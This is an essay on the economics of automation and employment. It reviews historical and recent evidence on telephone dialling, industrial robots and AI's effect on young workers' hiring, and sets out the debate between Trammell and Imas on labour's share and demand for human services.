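Telephone companies usually raised their prices when they introduced dialling, so cheaper calls don't explain the new jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some employers may have wanted these workers all along. A doctor, for instance, may have struggled to hire a stenographer while the telephone company was competing for the same young women. But in the cities where the Depression was most severe, employment fell after the changeover. Employers there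 may have had as much use for stenographers but less money to pay them.

### Did robots reduce employment?

The evidence on industrial robots, which weld, paint and pack in factories, varies more between countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compares 722 local labour markets in the US between 1990 and 2007. It uses each area's mix of industries to estimate its exposure to robots, and Detroit, with its car plants, ranks as the most exposed. According to Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, each additional robot reduced local employment by about six workers. The national loss was 3.3 workers per robot, because cheaper goods and higher profits supported jobs elsewhere.

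That comes to about 400,000 jobs, or less than half a percent of US employment. The national figure is less certain than the local one because it depends on how much the rest of the country gained from the robots, which comparing areas can't measure.

Germany had far more robots per worker, but *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used the same method and found no effect on total employment there. An earlier version, *German Robots* (Südekum, Dauth and colleagues), estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014, and that new service jobs fully made up for them. Many factory workers moved to new tasks in the same plant, often for better pay. Those who had to leave usually earned less. Young people made most of the adjustment, starting their careers in services because factories were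 hiring fewer of them.

The American and German results may differ partly because of unions. Dauth and colleagues found that German factories lost jobs mainly in areas with weaker unions.

Comparisons between firms can make robots look better for workers than they are. In France, firms that imported robots also tended to employ more people. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to growing demand, which led firms to buy robots and hire workers at the same time. The paper isolates the effect of automation and finds that it reduced employment.

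*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates from 33 studies and found very little overall effect of robots on employment. The effects were worse in the US and in manufacturing. Robots have clearly not caused mass unemployment, but they take over a narrow range of physical tasks, and most workers have never had a job that a robot could do.

### New job titles and changed jobs

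Many people now do work that nobody did a few generations ago. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, estimates that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had appeared since 1940. The estimate comes from comparing successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles. It probably exaggerates how much work has changed, because many new titles are specialised versions of old ones, such as "medical stenographer", an example from Feigenbaum and Gross.

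Not every invention creates new work. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the findings of Autor and his co-authors suggest it matters whether an invention extends what workers can do or replaces them.

When machines take over part of a job, the effect on pay depends partly on which tasks they leave. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024) compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380, because few people have a controller's training.

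David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks machines take over. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, so pay tends to rise and employment to fall. If they take over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay tends to fall and employment can grow. After 1980, computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid.

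### Shorter working hours

Some of the labour that machines saved went into shorter hours rather than new jobs. *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's calculation that the average American worker's hours fell from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 today. If everyone still worked 3,000 hours, 60 people could do what now takes 100. Tabarrok argues that a three-day week would reduce work by roughly as much as 40 percent unemployment, but would spread the reduction across all workers.

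People could afford to work less because each hour paid much more. Someone whose hourly pay triples can work 40 percent fewer hours and still earn 80 percent more. If AI lowers hourly pay instead, many people will want longer hours. Employers may also need pressure to offer shorter hours. Unions and governments fought for decades to get the eight-hour day.

### Did buyers want people, or just need them?

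The record is strong evidence that people find new things to spend money on when machines make the old ones cheaper, but much weaker evidence that they want a person to provide the new things. Restaurants hired more young women after telephone exchanges stopped hiring them, but a restaurant in 1930 had no other way to get food to the tables. In Germany, many of the jobs that made up for lost factory work were in services to other businesses, which mostly needed the work done and didn't specifically want a person to do it.

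Some of the new job titles since 1940, such as wind-turbine technician and cybersecurity analyst, came from new technology. Others, such as sommelier and drama therapist, owe more to rising incomes and changing tastes. The second group is closer to what Imas has in mind, but these workers did not face competition from machines either. Almost all of the new work needed people whether or not customers preferred them, so there is no good way to estimate what share came from that preference.

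Jobs that machines could take over almost completely are the most useful cases, and they are not encouraging. Bessen checked the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the lift operator. Some passengers must have liked being greeted by a person in uniform, but few buildings kept an operator once passengers could press the buttons themselves. Telephone callers also lost their local operators, though the telephone company made that decision, and callers couldn't pay extra to keep them.

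In a related argument, Trammell told Patel that a Mongolian herder centuries ago who imagined a much richer future might have expected people to have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers is still negligible. Singers are a rather narrow test, since Imas also counts teachers and nurses, whose numbers have grown enormously, though schools and hospitals could not have bought machines to replace them.

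Even the new machine-made goods created work for people. Trammell told Patel that capital receives only about half of what buyers pay for American computers and electronics, counting suppliers as well as the final factory, and workers receive the rest. So a household that spent all its extra money on electronics still supported jobs. The same spending might employ nobody if machines could make both the electronics and the machines that produce them.

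### Are workers like horses?

Horses are the standard example of workers that machines did replace. The number of horses and mules in the US grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the railways spread. Trains brought more goods to the stations, and horses hauled them the rest of the way. But trucks and tractors could do the hauling and ploughing too, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained. The sixty years of growth were a poor guide to how later machines would affect the demand for horses.

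Demand for transport kept growing, but that no longer helped the horses, and a lower price could not keep them in use. If a tractor did a horse's daily work for $3 and the horse's feed cost $4, a farmer would spend $1 more a day using the horse, even if he got it free. Wages can likewise fall below what workers need to live on.

Imas told Patel that workers differ from horses if buyers value having a person involved. A passenger in 1900 wanted to reach the station and didn't mind what pulled the cab, while a patient may value a diagnosis less if no doctor delivers it. Imas accepts that his argument holds only if this preference is strong enough and applies to enough jobs.

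Horses themselves partly illustrate his point. The US now has nearly 7 million of them, mostly for riding, sport and company, and their owners pay for them because they want a horse. The number seems to have recovered a good deal since 1960 as Americans got richer, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. It is still only about a quarter of the peak of some 26 million, when the country had less than a third as many people.

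Unlike horses, people can also own machines, vote and hire one another. But people who own no machines still need someone to pay them or some other source of income.

### When machines can do the new tasks too

We can't be sure from past automation what would happen if machines could do nearly everything, because displaced workers have always had tasks to move to that machines could not do. In the ten-task example, the new tasks create jobs only because people do them. If machines did all ten tasks and every new one, the industry could double its output without hiring anyone.

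Autor explains that programmers used to have to write out every step for a computer, so computers couldn't do things that people know how to do but can't fully explain, such as making a persuasive argument. Many workers who lost routine office and factory jobs moved into cleaning, care and food service. Computers could do little of that work, but the extra competition for jobs held down wages. AI can learn from examples instead. Autor hopes this will let people with less training do some of the work of doctors and lawyers, but AI's ability to learn this way also removes a limit that protected many jobs.

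Earlier workers usually also had more time to adjust, but the adjustment could still be painful. Factories wiped out the British handloom weavers' trade quite quickly after 1815. Autor notes that industrialisation took five decades to start raising working-class living standards.

Trammell expects machines will eventually make some goods with no human work anywhere in the supply chain. Labour's share of income would then depend on whether people tired of such goods, as in his example of satiation, or kept finding new ones to want. No economy has yet had goods like these, so we can't judge from past cases which is more likely.

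## What has AI done to employment so far?

AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Yet four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, few Americans are out of work. The unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree, who hold many of the jobs that Amodei expects AI to threaten, the rate fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who had a job was 80.7 percent, close to its highest level since 2001, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026).

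Job growth has been slow, though. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November and had added an average of only 67,000 a month over the previous year. Gould argues in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment fell in November because people left the labour force. The monthly figures support this, since unemployment fell by 200,000 people but employment rose by only 22,000. Over the year, the labour force grew by only 337,000 when measured consistently, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The published figures show the labour force shrinking by a million, but Berger explains that this is because the BLS adopted new population estimates in January without revising its earlier figures.

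None of this resembles mass unemployment, but an average over more than 160 million workers can hide serious losses in a small group.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such losses in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

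Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. The widely reported figure of 19 percent is this gap, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

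Older workers did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent overall, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement.

The two findings are compatible because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them had exposed jobs in 2022. The missing jobs therefore come to at most about 1.2 percent of all employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss, so total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 percent.

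Employment of young people fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. This matches the first stage of the process Axios described when reporting Amodei's forecast. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

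The 2025 versions of the paper reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, after adjusting for anything that affected a whole firm at once. The 19 percent figure doesn't include that adjustment. Without it, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 points in about a year, not the 6 that comparing 13 with 19 might suggest.

### Was AI the cause?

Interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring in the jobs that AI is good at. But the gap between young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or by 17.8 after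 allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office work.

The timing also suggests that AI doesn't explain the whole decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs. Up to mid-2020, their employment grew about 13 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Since then, their employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen by 30 points relative to the least exposed. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and were roughly complete by the time ChatGPT appeared. The other 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal, particularly since the decline continued after interest rates had peaked.

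Adjusting for education changes the result most. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would have hurt their job prospects even without AI. Or AI may be particularly good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The data can't separate these explanations.

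ADP's sample also has too many large firms. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points, and disagree most in education, health care and public administration. Young people have probably lost ground in white-collar industries, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in their summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

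### Do firms that use AI hire fewer people?

If AI caused the decline, we would expect it to be larger where people use AI more. In the ADP data, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and by less where they use it least. But these states differ in many other ways, so comparing individual firms would be more informative.

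Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared Danish workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as accounting, software development and teaching, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

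Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also declined in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer young people or dismiss more of them, relative to other workplaces. This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, at least up to 2024.

The study has two important limits. Its data end in December 2024, when most people used AI to draft text and answer questions, and agents could not yet do a day's work on their own. *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that users saved only 3 percent of their time on average, or about an hour of a 37-hour Danish working week, and few firms would cut staff for that. The comparison also misses anything that affects both firms with AI and firms without it. A firm without AI might stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon,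 or because a competitor with AI has taken its customers.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Studies of the whole workforce have found very little effect from AI. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the Budget Lab at Yale University found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. It also found that unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. Ryan Nunn, also of the Budget Lab, found "no strong evidence" of an effect in the data behind the monthly employment reports, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed jobs, but some signs that hiring of young workers into those jobs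 had slowed.

Such studies could easily miss the losses in the ADP data. Graduates who have never had a job have no previous occupation, so they aren't counted among unemployed people from exposed occupations. If the missing jobs amount to about 1 percent of employment, the share of all workers in exposed jobs will barely change.

Hiring also responds much faster than headcount. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 100 of whom leave each year, and firms normally hire 100 replacements, including 40 young people. If firms hire a quarter fewer young people, they hire 90 replacements, and the occupation shrinks by only 1 percent in a year. If they hire ten extra older workers instead, it doesn't shrink at all. This may be happening in France. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible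 fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*).

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). It also found that firms were hiring fewer young people even for jobs with little exposure to AI. These findings give more reason to doubt that AI caused the decline in youth hiring. A general slowdown, whatever its cause, hurts people looking for their first job more than people who already have one.

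| Evidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US, to June 2026 | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed jobs | 19% gap in employment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark, to December 2024 | Users and non-users of chatbots in exposed jobs | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |
| Yale Budget Lab, US | All workers, and the unemployed, over time | No shift away from exposed jobs |
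| Banque de France, since late 2022 | Young people's hiring in more and less exposed jobs | Larger fall in exposed jobs; headcount stable |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring in more and less exposed jobs | Fewer young hires in both |

These results suggest that firms in several countries have become reluctant to hire young people for office work, and that AI may explain part of this in the US, particularly since 2025. Experienced workers seem to have lost very little so far.

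### Why has high exposure led to so little job loss?

Exposure measures what AI could do, which can be very different from what happens to jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five or perhaps ten years. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that regulators have cleared, but the US has a shortage of radiologists. One reason is that an ageing population needs more scans. Another, which the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu emphasise in their book *Messy Jobs*, is that radiologists do more than read scans. They also check the patient's history, decide how urgent a case is, explain the result and sign the report.

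Slow adoption can explain some of the gap in other jobs. Even in Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, only 28 percent of workers used them daily, and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Of the users, 85 percent reported doing other work with the time they saved. Adoption has presumably grown a lot since then, though the New York Fed's survey found that few service firms spend heavily on AI.

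Customers may also have bought more of some products because AI made them cheaper, just as they bought more cloth when its price fell. Employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI, which fits this explanation, but to confirm it researchers would also need to know how far prices fell and how much more customers bought.

A less obvious explanation is that the tasks in a job depend on one another. A cook who gets most of the steps in a recipe right may still ruin the meal, to adapt an example from *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Imas's blog. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of production around this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to AI. In their version, the quality of a worker's output depends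 on the quality of each task, multiplied together, and a worker who hands some tasks to a machine can spend more time on the rest.

Suppose a consultant writes one report a day, and each report involves ten tasks. If she spends an hour on a task, she gets it right 90 percent of the time, and each doubling of the time halves her error rate. When AI can do a task, it gets it right 96 percent of the time. Clients pay $1,000 for a report without mistakes and nothing for one with mistakes.

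| Tasks AI does | Her hours on each remaining task | Chance of a report without mistakes | Average value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90¹⁰ = 35% | $349 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.96⁵ × 0.95⁵ = 63% | $631 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.96⁹ × 0.99 = 69% | $686 |
| 10 | – | 0.96¹⁰ = 66% | $665 |

If AI does nine of the ten tasks a worker needs to produce a report, an exposure index would rate her job as 90 percent exposed, but the report is worth almost twice as much as before. If AI can't do the tenth task, the report can't be finished without her, so she may be able to demand higher pay. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude that the usual indices overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another.

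The consultant loses this protection once AI can do the tenth task. She still does it better, but her skill now adds only $21 to the report's value.

Her job may be in danger even before that. With one task left, she could spend an hour on each of ten reports instead of ten hours on one, and the share free of mistakes would fall only from 69 percent to 62 percent. If a firm has ten such consultants and its clients want only ten reports a day, one consultant could do the remaining task on all of them. The other nine would together add about $620 a day, or less than $70 each, and the firm would probably dismiss most of them. The O-ring effect therefore protects jobs as well as pay only if clients want many more reports or lose a great deal from a small drop in quality.

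The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) argues that firms gain more from AI when it can do several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain. If a person needs ten minutes to check AI's work each time they take over from it, checking five steps takes ten minutes when the steps are consecutive and fifty when they are scattered. To avoid breaking a chain, a firm may even give AI a step that people do better. As the paper's model predicts, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps before and after it.

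Both models imply that employment could be stable for years and then change quickly. A small improvement might let AI do the last human task in a job, or connect two chains that a person used to separate. Gans and Goldfarb also find that, even when AI improves smoothly, automation may be worthwhile only if a firm automates several tasks at once. The absence of mass unemployment over the past four years is therefore weak evidence about the next four.

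### Is this evidence that payers want people?

We would expect stable employment if the people who pay for jobs want workers for reasons other than production, but also if AI is spreading slowly, customers are buying more, or most jobs still include something AI can't do.

Some of the data look favourable to the household version of the argument. In the year to October 2026, the US added an average of 67,000 jobs a month, about 30,000 of them in health care, and Imas counts much of health care as relational. But health care could also be adding jobs because the population is ageing and machines can't yet do most of a nurse's work. Exposure ratings don't separate work that AI can't do from work that clients don't want it to do, so growth in less exposed jobs could come from either. The least exposed occupations include many cleaning and health care jobs that AI can't do, but therapists and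 social workers also have relatively low ratings, even though some people already take their problems to chatbots.

Employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since 2022, while employment of older ones has held steady or grown, according to SIEPR. Many callers would presumably rather speak to a person, but if that preference were protecting these jobs, it should protect a 23-year-old about as well as a 45-year-old. The age gap suggests that firms value experience, or are slower to dismiss people than to stop hiring them. Callers also don't choose who answers, so the company can ignore their preference.

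The Danish results could support the organisational version, since firms adopted AI without reducing their staff. About 17 percent of chatbot users in workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output and writing policies on its use. Sammartino might see this as managers finding something for their people to do, though the new tasks may be useful. The time saving was also only 3 percent, which is too small to test whether managers would keep idle staff.

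To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see what happens to jobs that AI can do completely, as well as a person and for much less money, after payers have had several years to adopt it.

| Why employment has been stable | What should happen to these jobs |
|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI slowly | They decline as adoption catches up |
| Customers buy more at lower prices | They decline, because machines do the extra work too |
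| AI can't do every task | They decline, because no human task is left |
| Payers want a person | They survive where payers want a person enough to pay the wage |

Suppose AI could do everything a maths tutor and a bookkeeper do. If Imas is right, many families should keep paying for human tutors, and richer families should spend a larger share of their income on them, while bookkeepers lose their work. If tutors disappear as quickly as bookkeepers, the preference for human workers is too weak to matter much for employment. The comparison would have to exclude jobs that the law reserves for people, because customers can't choose AI for those.

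Researchers could start by using existing payroll data to compare occupations that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much time workers spend with clients. They would need to separate the effect of human contact from that of experience, which isn't easy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find faster employment growth for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, but their measure of such knowledge includes coaching others and resolving conflicts, which also involve human contact.

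Few large occupations seem to have reached the stage where we can fully test whether people will still pay for a human when AI can do the job. Taxi driving in the cities where Waymo operates may be the closest, and some passengers there already pay extra to travel without a driver.

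## Could people with money stop paying for human work?

Parents who prefer a human tutor today could stop hiring one later. They might invest the money instead, find something they would rather buy, or have better uses for the hour. Philip Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch, has set out most of these objections, and Imas has answered several of them. Trammell and Imas argue mainly about labour's share of income, which can fall far without anyone losing a job. Some of the objections therefore weaken Imas's forecast more than they weaken the claim that people will have work.

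### Investing instead of spending

Rich people keep most of their wealth invested. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial-arts instructors, as Patel and Imas discussed. He could spend far more on such things if he took his money out of Meta, but he prefers to let the company build data centres. Investment has also created jobs, but it may stop doing so once machines can build and run other machines.

Data centres already employ very few people for their cost. *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026) cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Once running, it will probably employ 50 to 150 people. The average American worker has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets to work with, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend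 more than $10 trillion on data centres through 2032. Krugman estimates that this capital will employ roughly 10 million fewer people than it would have in other industries.

Krugman expects weaker demand for labour to hold down wages and give owners more power over workers, but he does not expect 10 million more people to be unemployed. He credits Ricardo, who described a capitalist who built a machine and had less money left for wages.

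The estimate assumes that data centres replace other investment instead of adding to it. Some evidence supports this. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, reports that demand from AI firms has been pushing up prices for two years and that the higher costs are now reaching consumer electronics. Other firms presumably postpone some purchases in response, but not necessarily a dollar's worth for every dollar that AI firms spend. The $700,000 average probably also includes houses and roads, and a new house creates no permanent jobs. The figure of 10 million therefore seems too high, though Krugman is probably right that the boom will create few lasting jobs for its size.

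Trammell is more concerned with what happens after decades of saving. Suppose two owners each have $100 million in machines that earn 20 percent a year. One spends 90 percent of the income, half of it on human services, and invests the other 10 percent. The second owner invests 90 percent and spends 10 percent on machine-made goods.

| | At the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Spender's wealth | $100m | $149m |
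| Investor's wealth | $100m | $2,739m |
| Yearly spending on human services | $9m | $13.4m |
| As a share of the two owners' income | 22.5% | 2.3% |

The investor ends up with 95 percent of the wealth. More generally, Trammell argues that people who never tire of accumulating save the most, so in the long run their preferences determine labour's share. They may have motives other than greed. A philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible could use any amount of capital, and so could rivals for political or religious influence. Some rich people also compete for status through the sports teams, media companies or rocket firms they own, and might care little how many people work there.

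*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why such people don't already own nearly everything. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when owners accumulated capital faster than the workforce grew, returns on capital fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers would remove this limit. Fortunes also used to break up when heirs squandered them or foundations gave them away, but owners who lived much longer could keep reinvesting.

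Imas told Patel that investing becomes less attractive when people have enough of what machines make. Trammell partly agreed, and gave an example in which one robot can become a hundred by next year. If a robot is worth ten concert tickets today but only a tenth of a ticket next year, the hundred robots will also be worth ten tickets, so the owner gains nothing by waiting to buy tickets. Imas added that tycoons have usually wanted admiration as well as money, and have ended up buying things or building libraries. But he accepted that someone who only wanted to accumulate would behave as Trammell says, and he had no answer to the suggestion that a few such people might be enough.

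Trammell seems to have the stronger argument about labour's share, provided returns on capital stay high. But that doesn't mean jobs would disappear. In the table, spending on human services rises by almost half, and the investor's fortune takes nothing away from the people who provide them. Investors would threaten those jobs more directly if they outbid everyone else for land and energy, since customers who paid more for housing and electricity would have less to spend on services.

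The threat would also be greater if people who now spend heavily on services began to save more. If the owners in the hypothetical town cut their yearly spending on human work from $10 million to $5 million, the wage at which everyone has a job would fall from about $20,200 to $10,100. The wage would recover if the owners' investments doubled their income and they then spent $10 million again, but that might take years.

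### New things to buy

In Trammell's example where labour receives 99 percent of spending, people have tired of machine-made goods. In his essay for Forethought, he doubts this will happen, because people will want new inventions, like those his Mongolian herder failed to foresee. Most people with plenty of horses would rather have their first car than twice as many horses.

Trammell adds this to his formula by letting new inventions raise *N*, the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide:

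*u* = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

As before, *L* stays at 1. Suppose *K*, the quantity of capital's products, grows tenfold, from 5 to 50.

| | *K* | *N* | Spending on capital's products | Spending on labour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 17% |
| No new products | 50 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.37 | 99% |
| New products triple *N* | 50 | 15 | 1.78 | 0.37 | 17% |
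| *N* grows tenfold too | 50 | 50 | 18.4 | 0.37 | 2% |

New products can cancel labour's gain even if they don't keep pace with output. Tripling *N* is enough to return labour's share to where it started, and faster invention pushes it towards zero. Trammell expects AI to do much of the inventing. The outcome depends on the quality of products that don't exist yet, which nobody can estimate with any confidence.

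Trammell also doubts that being human will protect workers much by itself. Coca-Cola has a similar advantage, since only it can make Coke, and it can also limit the supply to keep the price up, which workers as a whole can't do. Yet Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, because other companies kept introducing drinks that people bought instead. Trammell allows that some human activities may resist such competition, such as chess, where people spend more in total to watch humans play than to watch computers. People may also invent new services for humans to perform, but he thinks there is far more room for invention with machines, because a human service can include only what a human can do.

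Coke's history is less discouraging for employment than for labour's share. Trammell notes that the supply of soda per American has grown by a large multiple over the past century. If it had grown fivefold since 1940, the average American would be drinking twice as much Coke even if Coke's share of the market had fallen from 50 to 20 percent. Spending on human work could likewise grow while its share of the economy shrank. At a given wage, new products would reduce employment only if they led people to spend less on human services than before. An AI-made drug might do this if it kept people healthy enough to need fewer nurses.

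### Performers, nurses and billionaires

Trammell and Imas argued about these new products in the spring of 2026. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas suggested that Trammell was asking about labour's share in the very long run, while he himself was asking where people in rich countries would spend their money and find work as AI made goods cheaper. Trammell replied in the comments that, if so, his own question was the relevant one for labour's future share. He argued that AI will create new products as well as make old ones cheaper, and that Imas's formal model leaves out the new ones. Imas conceded that he had overstated the difference between their questions. Both expect many new products, but Imas thinks they won't outweigh the shift towards human services.

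The disagreement is partly about which services to count. Trammell often uses performers as his example. US wages in all of arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Imas calls performers a "red herring", because his relational sector is much broader and he expects personal contact to become the main thing customers pay for in teaching, care and hospitality. Trammell agreed that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, the share of spending on relational goods may have risen a lot and could keep rising.

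Imas's category is more relevant to employment, but most of its workers have never competed with machines. Performers, however, have competed with recordings and films for about a century. Trammell notes that people spend much more on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more than a cinema ticket. This comparison is a narrow test, but it is closer to the situation teachers may face.

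They also disagreed about whether billionaires' spending shows what other people may want when they are richer. Imas argues that it does, since very rich people buy handmade clothes and art and eat hand-prepared food. Trammell objects that it shows only how people with a lot of money choose among today's products. Someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would be a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money now, because most of what the American buys did not exist then.

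Imas answered that today's billionaires often choose a craftsman's work even though they could buy a cheap factory version, an option medieval lords did not have. He thinks craftsmen lost most of their customers to factories because ordinary households had little money to spare, so demand for craftsmen's work could return as people get richer.

The history of domestic service supports Trammell's warning. In Edwardian Britain richer families had more servants, but the number of servants per family fell as the country grew richer. Imas has a point about clothes and food, for which good machine-made alternatives exist, although he gives no figures for billionaires' spending on handmade versions. But even a billionaire can't yet buy a machine that fully replaces a nurse or a child's teacher. We can therefore learn something from billionaires' spending about the prospects of tailors and cooks,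 but little about most of the jobs Imas has in mind.

### Is an hour with a person worth the time?

A concert or a music lesson also takes up the customer's time, and getting richer doesn't add hours to the day. Trammell describes this with another formula:

*u* = (1 − *L*)*N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*.

Here *L* is the fraction of their time a person spends on human services. *K* is still the quantity of machine-made goods, and *N* is now their quality. The person's satisfaction would be 1 if they spent all their time on human services and *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) if they spent none. When the second number is greater than 1, every minute spent on a human service makes them worse off, so they want none, even if it is free.

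With *K* at 3, for example, 1 − e^(−*K*) is 0.95. If *N* is 1, machines provide 0.95 and the person prefers human services. If *N* rises to 2, machines provide 1.9 and the person has no use for human services. Without better quality, a larger quantity of goods could not have done this, because 1 − e^(−*K*) never reaches 1. Trammell compares human services to slow, bumpy horses, which most people wouldn't go back to riding even for free. He thinks other limits work the same way. A dinner cooked by a person uses up appetite for a healthier and tastier one, and a handmade chair takes up room in the house.

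The result is all-or-nothing because the formula treats every hour alike. But most people like variety, so someone who has spent six hours in a wonderful virtual world may still want a dance class with a human teacher. Demand for human services would then shrink but not disappear.

The formula also holds the value of time with a person at 1 while machines improve. Imas expects machines to make that time more valuable too, for instance by freeing doctors from paperwork. If its value rose to 2, people would give up human services only if machine-made experiences were worth more than 2. Trammell answers that once robots can do everything people can, technology should improve the robots' services by at least as much, which would leave human services with only the advantage of being human.

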